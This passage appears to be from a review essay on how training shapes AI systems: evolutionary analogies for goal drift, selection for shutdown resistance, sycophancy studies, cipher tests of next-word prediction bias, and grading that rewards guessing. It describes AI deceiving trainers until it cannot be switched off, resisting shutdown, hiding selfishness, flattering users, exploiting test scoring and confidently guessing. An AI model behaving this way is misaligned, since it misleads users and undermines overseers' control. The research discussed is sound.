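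Griffiths argued in the same talk that efficient use of limited resources also gives people their generality. He doubted that more data and computation would make machine learning similarly general. LLMs have since come to handle a wide variety of tasks, largely through such increases, which weakens the claim that generality depends on human-like scarcity. However, their training text records what billions of people learned under human limits, so their generality did not arise independently of those limits.

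A machine that acts on people's behalf also needs to understand limits it does not have. In Griffiths's 2019 example, a superintelligent system observes that humans have not found a cure for cancer. If it assumed that people always choose the best possible action, it might conclude that they do not want one. To infer what they want, it has to work out what a mind with a small brain and a short life would do to pursue the same goal. It can do this by modeling human limits without sharing them.

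## Whether machines acquire the drives that evolution gave animals, 2021 to 2026

### The argument from contraception

Bostrom and Sandberg used contraception as an example of people doing well to ignore what natural selection favours. Writers on AI risk use the same example but compare the developer to natural selection. They argue that if selection for reproduction produced people who often prefer not to reproduce, training a machine toward one goal may produce a machine that pursues another.

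Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on these risks, argued in 2022 that even if a machine is trained hard on an exact measure of error, it does not acquire that measure as an internal goal that it will keep pursuing in new surroundings. A drive only has to produce the right behaviour where the selection or training takes place. The human sex drive led to more children before reliable contraception than it does now, though the drive has hardly changed. Similarly, a machine might please people during training only because they can switch it off, and stop once they no longer can.

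The weak version of the inference is that a trained system may depart from its developers' intentions by some unknown amount when circumstances change. The strong version is that human history shows the departure will be enormous by default.

Quintin Pope objects that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly. It shaped the brain's learning rules and reward circuitry, and each person's values then formed through experience. Gradient descent changes the network that does the machine's thinking, so Pope considers learning within a lifetime the better comparison. Human learning also provides more evidence, since billions of people have acquired values but the human species evolved only once. In a rough estimate, he gave human learning about 60 percent of the weight in predicting machine values and human evolution about 4 percent. He later moved much of the weight to experiments on machine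 learning itself.

Pope adds that evolution could not have made people value genetic fitness, because selection acts only on traits that vary. None of their ancestors had the concept, so none valued it more than others did. An LLM, by contrast, has processed many uses of words such as "honesty" before a developer tries to reward honest answers.

Human learning is not an entirely reassuring precedent either. Pope points out that people do not simply maximise the activity of their reward circuitry. Most would refuse to press a button that did so if it also killed a member of their family. But their values are usually recognisably connected to what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a world without them. This fits the weak version of the inference better than the strong one. Even so, evolution produced human reward circuitry, whereas a machine's reward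 is whatever its developer can measure.

Another reply is that fitness measures selection but is not its target. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets all of them breed but only half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes two offspring, the average fitness is 2 for pale moths and 1 for dark ones. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths, but the breeder was selecting for colour. In nature, the favoured trait can also change. Soot from English factories gave dark peppered moths better camouflage from birds, and pale ones regained the advantage when the pollution fell.

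On this view, evolution gave people many separate drives, including desires for sex, for children and for their children's safety, and people still have them. People also limited how many children they had before modern contraception. Bugos and McCarthy reported in 1984 that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, ended in infanticide. In a 2022 survey, 78 percent of respondents had children or wanted them. If a developer consistently rewards one thing, a machine might stay closer to it than people have stayed to reproduction.

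Defenders of the analogy can accept much of this. Whichever colour helped the moths survive became more common, so the favoured traits all served survival and reproduction. Similarly, when a program learns Go by playing against copies of itself, a trick earns rewards only until its opponents learn to counter it, but the goal is always to win. The weak version requires only that old drives have new consequences, as in the case of falling birth rates. The strong version loses its main support, because most people still pursue the things their ancestors pursued. The human precedent is therefore evidence that a trained machine may have a residual bias, but not that the bias will be large.

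### Whether gradient descent would produce friendship

Pope uses the differences between evolution and gradient descent to set aside a discouraging precedent, while Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use them to set aside the encouraging precedent that evolution produced people who care about each other. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that gradient descent would probably find different solutions even if a machine were trained in exactly the environment of early humans.

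Their main reason is the small size of the genome. Human ancestors did better if they looked like good friends. A handful of genes could not hold complete instructions for lying, and people had to look honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. Genes that made people real friends were a simple way to produce the right appearance. Gradient descent can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so that shortcut is less necessary.

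Yudkowsky and Soares add that even evolution would almost certainly not produce the same result if it started again from the jellyfish. Lions, for example, routinely kill cubs fathered by other males. Learning to predict friendly people also doesn't make a machine friendly, since a machine can learn what drunk people say without getting drunk.

Nobody has tested this argument on friendship. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that gradient descent also has some bias toward simple solutions, so the argument depends largely on how strong that bias is. Mingard and colleagues' small networks repeatedly reached the same few solutions, so gradient descent does not reach all the solutions that fit the data equally often. It is unknown whether real concern for others would be a simpler solution for a large network than storing a vast number of friendly replies. One could test this by training some networks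 through an artificial genome like Shuvaev's and others directly, rewarding both for cooperating, and then checking which still cooperate when cheating becomes safe.

The same contrast led Yudkowsky and Soares to make what they call a "wild guess" that the LLMs of 2024 were mostly enormous collections of shallow, overlapping patterns. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 126 layers, each with about four operations in sequence, so it can perform only about 500 sequential steps for each token. If the guess is right, there may be no single drive behind such a model's behaviour. Models that write out their reasoning can take many more steps, because each token builds on earlier ones. By August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares thought the latest models already seemed somewhat less shallow.

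### When selection favours self-preservation

Selection might favour self-preservation and dominance in machines even if no developer trains for them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition among companies, armed forces and AI systems will create this selection. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which do not include having genes. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

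The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes the result in general terms:

Δ*Z* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)] / *W*

Here *z* is a system's value for some trait, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, and *Z* and *W* are the averages of *z* and *w*. The first term is the covariance between the trait and the number of successors. The second term is the average effect of changes between a system and its successors.

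In an invented example, 10 percent of the AI systems in use are hard to switch off (*z* = 1) and the rest are easy (*z* = 0). Owners hesitate to replace the hard ones, so these leave an average of 1.2 successors, while the others leave 1. The covariance between *z* and the number of successors is 0.018, and the mean number of successors, *W*, is 1.02. If successors are exact copies, the share of systems that are hard to switch off rises to 11.8 percent in one round. But if developers remove the trait from a fifth of the successors that would have inherited it, the second term is −0.024 and the share falls to 9.4 percent. If they remove it from 15 percent of those successors, the share stays at 10 percent.

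Hendrycks expects competition to overwhelm such corrections. He argues that an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will generally do better for its owner. Companies that hold back will lose to their competitors. Companies will also stop checking an AI's work after months without an error. Each new generation of AIs could eventually take only minutes. He thinks oversight has already begun to erode, because developers moved from programs with explicit rules, such as Deep Blue, to neural networks that are more capable but harder to understand.

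He defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. An AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. Selfish behaviour under this definition need not involve any drive to dominate. Parents spread their genes by caring for their children, and they can do so out of love. If customers prefer an AI that looks after their interests, doing so helps it spread.

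*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Hendrycks reaches extreme conclusions without a formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics have many. The invented example shows why a model matters. Lewontin's three conditions hold whether or not developers remove the trait, but the trait declines if they remove it and spreads if they don't.

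The philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their criticism on a similar point in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and often kill aggressive ones or prevent them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, while AI models are domesticated because companies decide which ones to develop and release. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

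Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, they would probably come to resist being switched off.

| Condition | Who relies on it | Whether it holds for commercial models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models vary | Hendrycks; Boudry and Friederich accept it | Yes |
| New models resemble earlier ones | Hendrycks; Boudry and Friederich accept it | Yes, since developers reuse designs, data and sometimes weights |
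| Some models spread more than others | Hendrycks; Boudry and Friederich accept it | Yes, through the choices of customers and companies |
| Competition overrides what developers want | Hendrycks | Disputed |
| Models control their own copying | Boudry and Friederich, for the feral case | Not in ordinary commercial use |

One product can meet the first three conditions by itself. OpenAI had made five major updates to the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT by May 2025 (Willison, 2025), and it could keep or withdraw each one. A model can also inherit from another company's model, which makes this inheritance less like biological descent. Tülu 3, an open model, starts from weights that Meta trained for Llama 3.1.

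Boudry and Friederich argue that competition can make technology safer. Flying and nuclear power became safer as regulators and courts penalised accidents, and airline customers did too. They acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a nuclear reactor and that its developers understand it less well, but reply that breeders controlled which traits they selected without understanding genes. But breeders also got unwanted results, such as poisonous potatoes.

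A machine that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would have to be selfish already, so this scenario does not explain where the selfishness came from. They set aside a separate argument that a capable system might protect itself without having been selected to do so, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Domestication alone would not rule out this kind of self-protection.

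Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a process between deliberate breeding and blind selection, in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning the result. Rating chatbot answers can work the same way. Hendrycks pointed out that people who reward an AI for being right are really rewarding it for saying what they think is right.

### Sycophancy in trained models

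Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong or bad for them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the assistants Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The assistants praised a poem or argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. If a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

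To find out whether human ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They then fitted a model of which answer people had preferred:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ*α*<sub>*i*</sub>*φ*<sub>*i*</sub>))

Here *φ*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and *α*<sub>*i*</sub> is the feature's weight. A weight of 0.24 raises the probability from 50 to 56 percent, which was about the largest effect of any single feature. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also favoured truthful answers.

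Developers often train a preference model on such ratings and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so reward cannot have been the only cause.

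OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

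*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users liked it in trials against the earlier version. This is close to unconscious selection, because users' short-term approval favoured a trait that the company did not want. OpenAI quickly withdrew the update, which supports Boudry and Friederich's view that developers can select against such a trait once they notice it. However, the update combined several changes, so OpenAI's account is not a controlled experiment.

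Models trained on task rewards also sometimes exploit the scoring, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

Newer measurements suggest that much sycophancy comes from imitation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each major stage of training. After pretraining, the models learned to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Developers then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, and OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The averages for the three models, in percent, are:

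| Sycophantic behaviour | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one under pressure | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Flattering or overly accommodating advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine pairings of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. The large increases in agreement with opinions and in accommodating advice came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3's rate of siding with users' opinions also rose later, from 82 percent after preference training to 94 percent after the last stage, even though that stage rewarded checkable results.

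Yang and colleagues also looked inside each model for a pattern of activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each set of training data activated it. The four sets that activated it most strongly were all from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers caution that this does not prove the data caused the behaviour.

These results do not contradict OpenAI's account. The three models have only 3 to 8 billion weights, and none was trained on live ratings from chatbot users. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning also often come from other chatbots, which may have become sycophantic through rewards. A new model could then learn the trait by imitating them.

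Human ratings favour agreement only weakly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of ratings. In the collection Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. When users made mistaken moral claims, raters favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but disfavoured it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, so a developer's choice of raters and instructions matters.

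Many developers now use AI judges instead of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, models trained with judges that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

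Their largest effect, an increase of about 7 points in inappropriate agreement across 14 models, came from placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question. This required no training or other change to the weights, so a company can reduce this part of the problem by changing what it puts before the question.

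## The marks that next-word prediction leaves, 2023 to 2026

Sycophancy is hard to trace to one stage of training because it can enter a model through example answers, ratings or rewards. The effects of pretraining are easier to predict because its objective is simple. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that next-word prediction should make a model more accurate at producing common text than rare text, even when a task has only one right answer.

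### From a training task to a prediction

The teleological approach starts from what shaped the system, in this case training a neural network to predict the next word of Internet text. The next step is to work out which habits this training favours. Neural networks learn statistical regularities, and the relevant ones here are the frequencies of particular word sequences on the Internet. The last step is to test the system on tasks where relying on those frequencies would hurt its performance. McCoy and colleagues mostly chose puzzles that a simple procedure solves equally well whatever the words are.

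*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as computational-level analysis. The term comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what problem a system solves from how it solves it.

The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". People on Internet forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide puzzle hints from readers who don't want to see them yet. A shift of 12 is just as simple, but it is over 100 times rarer in Internet text.

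To decode a message, a model has to find the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

*P*(input | output) measures how well the coded message fits a candidate answer. *P*(output) is the prior, the probability of that answer as a piece of text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a fit of zero, so the prior would make no difference. A trained network's estimates are imperfect, so several candidates remain possible and the prior influences which one it outputs.

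One of the coded test sentences was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 answered "changed" instead of "chanted". Some invented odds show how this could happen. If "changed" is 100 times as probable as "chanted" in that position, and the model's reading of the cipher favours "chanted" by 9 to 1, the odds of the right answer are 9 to 100, a probability of 8 percent. Evidence of 1,000 to 1 from the cipher would raise the odds to 10 to 1, or 91 percent. If the original word had been "changed", evidence of 9 to 1 would have been enough for 99.9 percent. A model that reads the cipher equally well in both cases can therefore decode the likely sentence correctly and still get the unlikely one wrong.

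McCoy and colleagues claim that an LLM should behave as if it carried out this calculation, not that it does. From this they derive predictions of different strengths. Accuracy should fall when the right answer is improbable text, because some uncertainty nearly always remains. It should also fall when the task is rare, because a model with little practice at a shift of 12 will read the cipher less reliably. Improbable input should usually matter less, since neural networks can often handle new examples of a familiar kind. The exception is a task that a model can do only if it has come across that particular input before.

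### The tests on GPT-4

The 2023 experiments tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0.

For likely text, they took 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service. For less likely text, they had another language model replace some of the words in these sentences with grammatical but surprising ones of the same length. For the least likely text, they shuffled the altered sentences, leaving the first and last words in place. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". They used GPT-2 to check how probable each set was.

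Most prompts described the task and asked for the answer, adding an example if the instructions might be unclear. Many of the puzzles involved letters, which could make them an unfair test of models that process tokens. The experimenters therefore asked both GPT models to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens, and each got more than 99 percent right.

GPT-4's accuracy in the 2023 experiments, in percent, was:

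| Task | Comparison | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Likely sentence or shuffled words | 51 | 13 |
| Reversing a list of words | Likely sentence or shuffled words | 97 | 53 |
| Translating from Pig Latin | Likely sentence or shuffled words | 83 | 28 |
| Moving misplaced articles back | Likely sentence or shuffled words | 83 | 2 |
| Forming an acronym | Answer is a common or rare word | 76 | 67 |
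| Translating into Pig Latin | Common or rare variant | 42 | 23 |
| Forming an acronym | From first or second letters | 76 | 3 |
| Multiplying and adding | Celsius to Fahrenheit, or an arbitrary formula | 33 | 0 |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical or reverse order | 80 | 32 |

With 100 sentences in each condition, a score of 51 percent has a standard error of 5 points, so chance cannot explain the gap between 51 and 13 percent. The result for the article-moving task is harder to interpret, because unlikely answers in that task also have unlikely inputs. In the arithmetic task, the gap between the two formulas remained when the experimenters chose inputs that gave both formulas the same answers.

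Pig Latin moves the first consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Its variants differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. "And" becomes "andway" in the most common variant and "andhay" in a rare one. In one large collection of text, McCoy and colleagues found 68 descriptions of Pig Latin that used "way" and 8 that used "hay". Switching between these two variants changes only one letter in some of the words, but it changed GPT-4's accuracy substantially.

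The sorting task included numbers as a control. In C4, a large collection of web text, alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order, while the phrases "ascending order" and "descending order" occur about equally often. GPT-4 scored 80 percent when it sorted words in alphabetical order and 32 percent in reverse alphabetical order. With numbers, it scored 82 percent in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order. If GPT-4 had trouble with reverse order in general, it should have had trouble sorting numbers in descending order too.

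The experimenters also tested every shift from 1 to 25. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of likely sentences with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3 (which Julius Caesar used), and about 50 percent with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2 percent with a shift of 2, and less than 3 percent with every other shift. The amount of counting cannot explain this pattern, because a shift of 2 takes more counting than a shift of 1 and less than a shift of 3.

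However, a shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, and GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of forum posts and explanations of ciphers. OpenAI has not published that text, so outsiders cannot check this. McCoy and colleagues also found that Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method of decoding, although its accuracy still rose sharply at 13.

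The content of the wrong answers provides evidence for the Bayesian account that the scores alone cannot. In one test, the experimenters replaced a single word in each likely sentence with a similar but improbable one, such as "chanted" for "changed". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the probable word more often than the correct one, turning "otters" into "others", for example. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 often produced a famous quotation unrelated to the message, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. A model would do this if it could extract almost nothing from the cipher and had to rely on the prior.

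General word frequency did not explain every error. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", a much rarer word, apparently because the instructions had mentioned ciphers. This is still a sensitivity to probability, since "decryption" is more likely in a text about ciphers.

Counting gave similar results. When GPT-4 counted the words in a list, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in text (0.84) than with the size of that number (0.70). Large numbers tend to be rarer, so the experimenters also compared frequent numbers with less frequent ones that differed by at most two, and accuracy was much higher for the frequent numbers.

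As predicted, improbable input usually had little effect. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21 percent of likely sentences in rot-13 and 11 percent of the least likely ones. Rot-13 also allows a direct comparison of input and output, because it shifts each letter by 13 places, half the alphabet, so the same operation encodes and decodes. Improbable text lowered accuracy more as output than as input. GPT-4 got 51 percent right when the output was ordinary English and 21 percent when it was rot-13 text.

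Birthdays were the expected exception, because no procedure can derive a birthday from a name, so the model has to have stored it. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99 percent of the public figures whom web pages mention most often and 23 percent of those they mention least.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that these models would struggle with some tasks because they learn from text and have no bodies. They asked GPT-4 to replace each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard, which is easy for a person with a keyboard. GPT-4 scored 0 percent. It scored only 12 percent when the prompt listed the replacement for every letter, so the lack of a keyboard explains only part of the failure. GPT-4 also had trouble applying a list of rules consistently.

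### A model trained to reason

Asking GPT-4 to write out intermediate steps raised its accuracy on ciphers, but common shifts and likely sentences remained easier. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. Under the teleological approach, this training should help with such puzzles, but some of the old effects should remain because o1-preview had probably also been trained at length on next-word prediction.

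McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1-preview often outperformed older models, especially at moving articles, but still did better when the answer was more likely. On the cipher task, its accuracy rose from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely. It showed the same pattern when it translated from Pig Latin, moved articles and reversed lists.

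The largest gains for o1-preview were on rare versions of common tasks. It formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9 percent accuracy, compared with 3 percent for GPT-4, and from first letters with 100 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for GPT-4. Its scores on the common and rare versions were close in all five pairs of tasks.

Scores near 100 percent can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When the coded sentences were less likely, it also decoded them better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

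OpenAI hid the model's reasoning but reported its length in tokens, which provided another measure. In all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more tokens for rare ciphers and second-letter acronyms than for the common versions, even though its accuracy was almost the same. For the other three pairs of tasks, it used about the same number of tokens on both versions.

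McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways in which the preference for probable text could persist. It could affect each word as the model writes out its reasoning, or make the model favour lines of reasoning that lead to plausible-looking answers. In either case, the new training had weakened the bias without removing it. But comparing o1-preview with GPT-4 does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI may have changed much else between the two models. The comparison also cannot show whether reinforcement learning gave o1-preview new abilities or made better use of existing ones.

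Both studies describe models that developers have long since replaced. Nobody appears to have published a full repeat of the experiments on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, although two recent papers include shift ciphers.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method for generating better instructions for LLMs. It cites earlier work in which GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.1 model did well on letter shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and less well on others. The new instructions helped more on the less common shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini at its low setting. This suggests clearer instructions can close part of the gap without further training. But the benefit was uneven. With a shift of 10, Llama improved noticeably while GPT-4o got worse.

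Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) measured the prior more directly in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string contains no evidence about the shift, so any consistent preference must come from the model. They estimated each model's underlying preferences from the probability it gave to each shift from 0 to 25.

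All three models that Cheng and colleagues tested gave some shifts more probability than others. Google's Gemma 3, in versions with about 1 billion and 4 billion weights, favoured small shifts. The larger version strongly favoured one shift in particular, which the researchers suggest may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher. A Llama 3.2 model with about 3 billion weights spread probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts. The companies presumably trained on similar web text, so these differences suggest that the frequency of each shift on the Internet is not the only influence on the models' probabilities.

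The experiment used small models and measured their preferences rather than their accuracy on real messages. It is therefore an open question whether unlikely answers still reduce the accuracy of the best current models.

### How training and grading reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also use birthdays as a central example to explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

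Language models tend to give a date even when asked for a birthday that is missing from their data. This tendency may be an inherited limit. Kalai and colleagues trace it first to pretraining and then to the way developers grade models afterwards. The missing knowledge is not an inherited limit, because no learner could know such a birthday.

Their argument about pretraining compares producing a true statement with recognising one. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of valid statements and randomly chosen errors, and a classifier has to sort them. Any language model can act as this classifier if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. In the simplest case, without separate prompts, the model's rate of producing errors then satisfies

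err ≥ 2 × err<sub>class</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here err<sub>class</sub> is the share of statements the classifier gets wrong, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The term *δ* measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with their share of the training data.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is right and 364 are wrong. Each has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. Since the right date makes up half of the test, err<sub>class</sub> is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. If the model chooses a date at random, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7 percent.

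A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. But if that reply is rare in the training text, the model would be badly calibrated, and its large *δ* would cancel the bound. The theorem therefore does not make hallucination inevitable, though it does imply that a model which matches the statistics of its training text will produce errors wherever it cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones. Pretraining pushes models toward this match. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

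Kalai and colleagues also roughly estimate how many errors to expect. They build on Alan Turing's method for estimating the probability of things that have not yet appeared in a sample, which uses the share of the sample made up of things that have appeared exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data occur only once, they expect a base model, one that has had only pretraining, to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This agrees with GPT-4's much better performance on the birthdays of famous people.

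The exact theorem subtracts several corrections from the share *s* of facts that occur once:

err ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*N* is the number of training examples, and |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. Assuming the facts follow no pattern, the inequality holds with at least 99 percent probability. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the bound for birthdays is 18 percent. With one million examples, it is about 8 percent, so the 20 percent figure is a good approximation only for very large collections of facts.

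Other errors come from a poor method rather than missing information. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Better training can therefore fix this error, but longer reasoning cannot supply a birthday that the model doesn't know.

The argument applies to any model that learns to match the distribution of its training text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time. McCoy and colleagues likewise say that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences. Current LLMs acquire these tendencies through next-word prediction, but another way of learning from the same text might produce them too.

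Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward it for guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a guess with little chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the other gave partial credit.

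The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If a model has a probability *c* of being right, answering earns it an average of *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 points for 90 percent.

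Suppose that two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20 percent chance of guessing each of the rest. One admits ignorance and the other always guesses:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that admits ignorance | Expected score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 76 |
| 1 point | 70 | 52 |
| 3 points | 70 | 4 |

Under the usual scoring, a developer who chooses the model with the higher score gets the one that makes 24 false statements. The test therefore selects for guessing, much as users' short-term approval selected for flattery in GPT-4o.

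The calculation shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the hallucination in actual chatbots the incentive causes. Some kinds of later training have reduced hallucination even though the main tests still rewarded guessing. A developer could measure the effect by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with penalties for wrong answers and one without, and comparing how many false statements each makes on new questions. The developer should also count the right answers each copy withholds, since a model can avoid errors by answering almost nothing.

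### Controls that could answer the objections

McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that people also process probable sentences more easily and often do better on a task they have practised than on a similar new one. They suspect that people are less sensitive to probability than LLMs are, because people can hold steps in memory and apply an explicit rule. But they did not test people, so they do not claim strongly that the effects are unique to machines.

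A control experiment would give people the same coded sentences, a printed alphabet and plenty of time. If they apply the rule letter by letter, a shift of 12 should be about as easy as a shift of 13. The experiment should compare the size of the accuracy gap between the two shifts in people and models, since their overall accuracy may differ for other reasons. A second group should have to answer quickly, because GPT-4 answered most prompts without writing out any steps. If only the hurried group showed a large gap, much of the difference between people and the LLMs of 2023 would come from having the chance to work through a problem. That would also fit the smaller effects in o1-preview.

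People and models need to be compared on guessing too. Kalai and colleagues point out that students also bluff in exams, but that people learn outside school that expressing uncertainty is valuable. Giving people and models the same questions, with the same stated penalties for mistakes, would show which adjust their guessing better.

People can also make an explanation based on purpose fit almost any result after the fact, as Gould and Lewontin complained about biology. McCoy and colleagues cite that complaint and accept that such explanations can mislead. Some of their results would have been hard to predict without the theory, especially that improbable input had only a small effect and that there was no gap in sorting numbers. Other results did not fit the theory. GPT-4 was slightly better at counting emojis than letters, although the experimenters had chosen emojis as the less probable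 characters, and they have no clear explanation.

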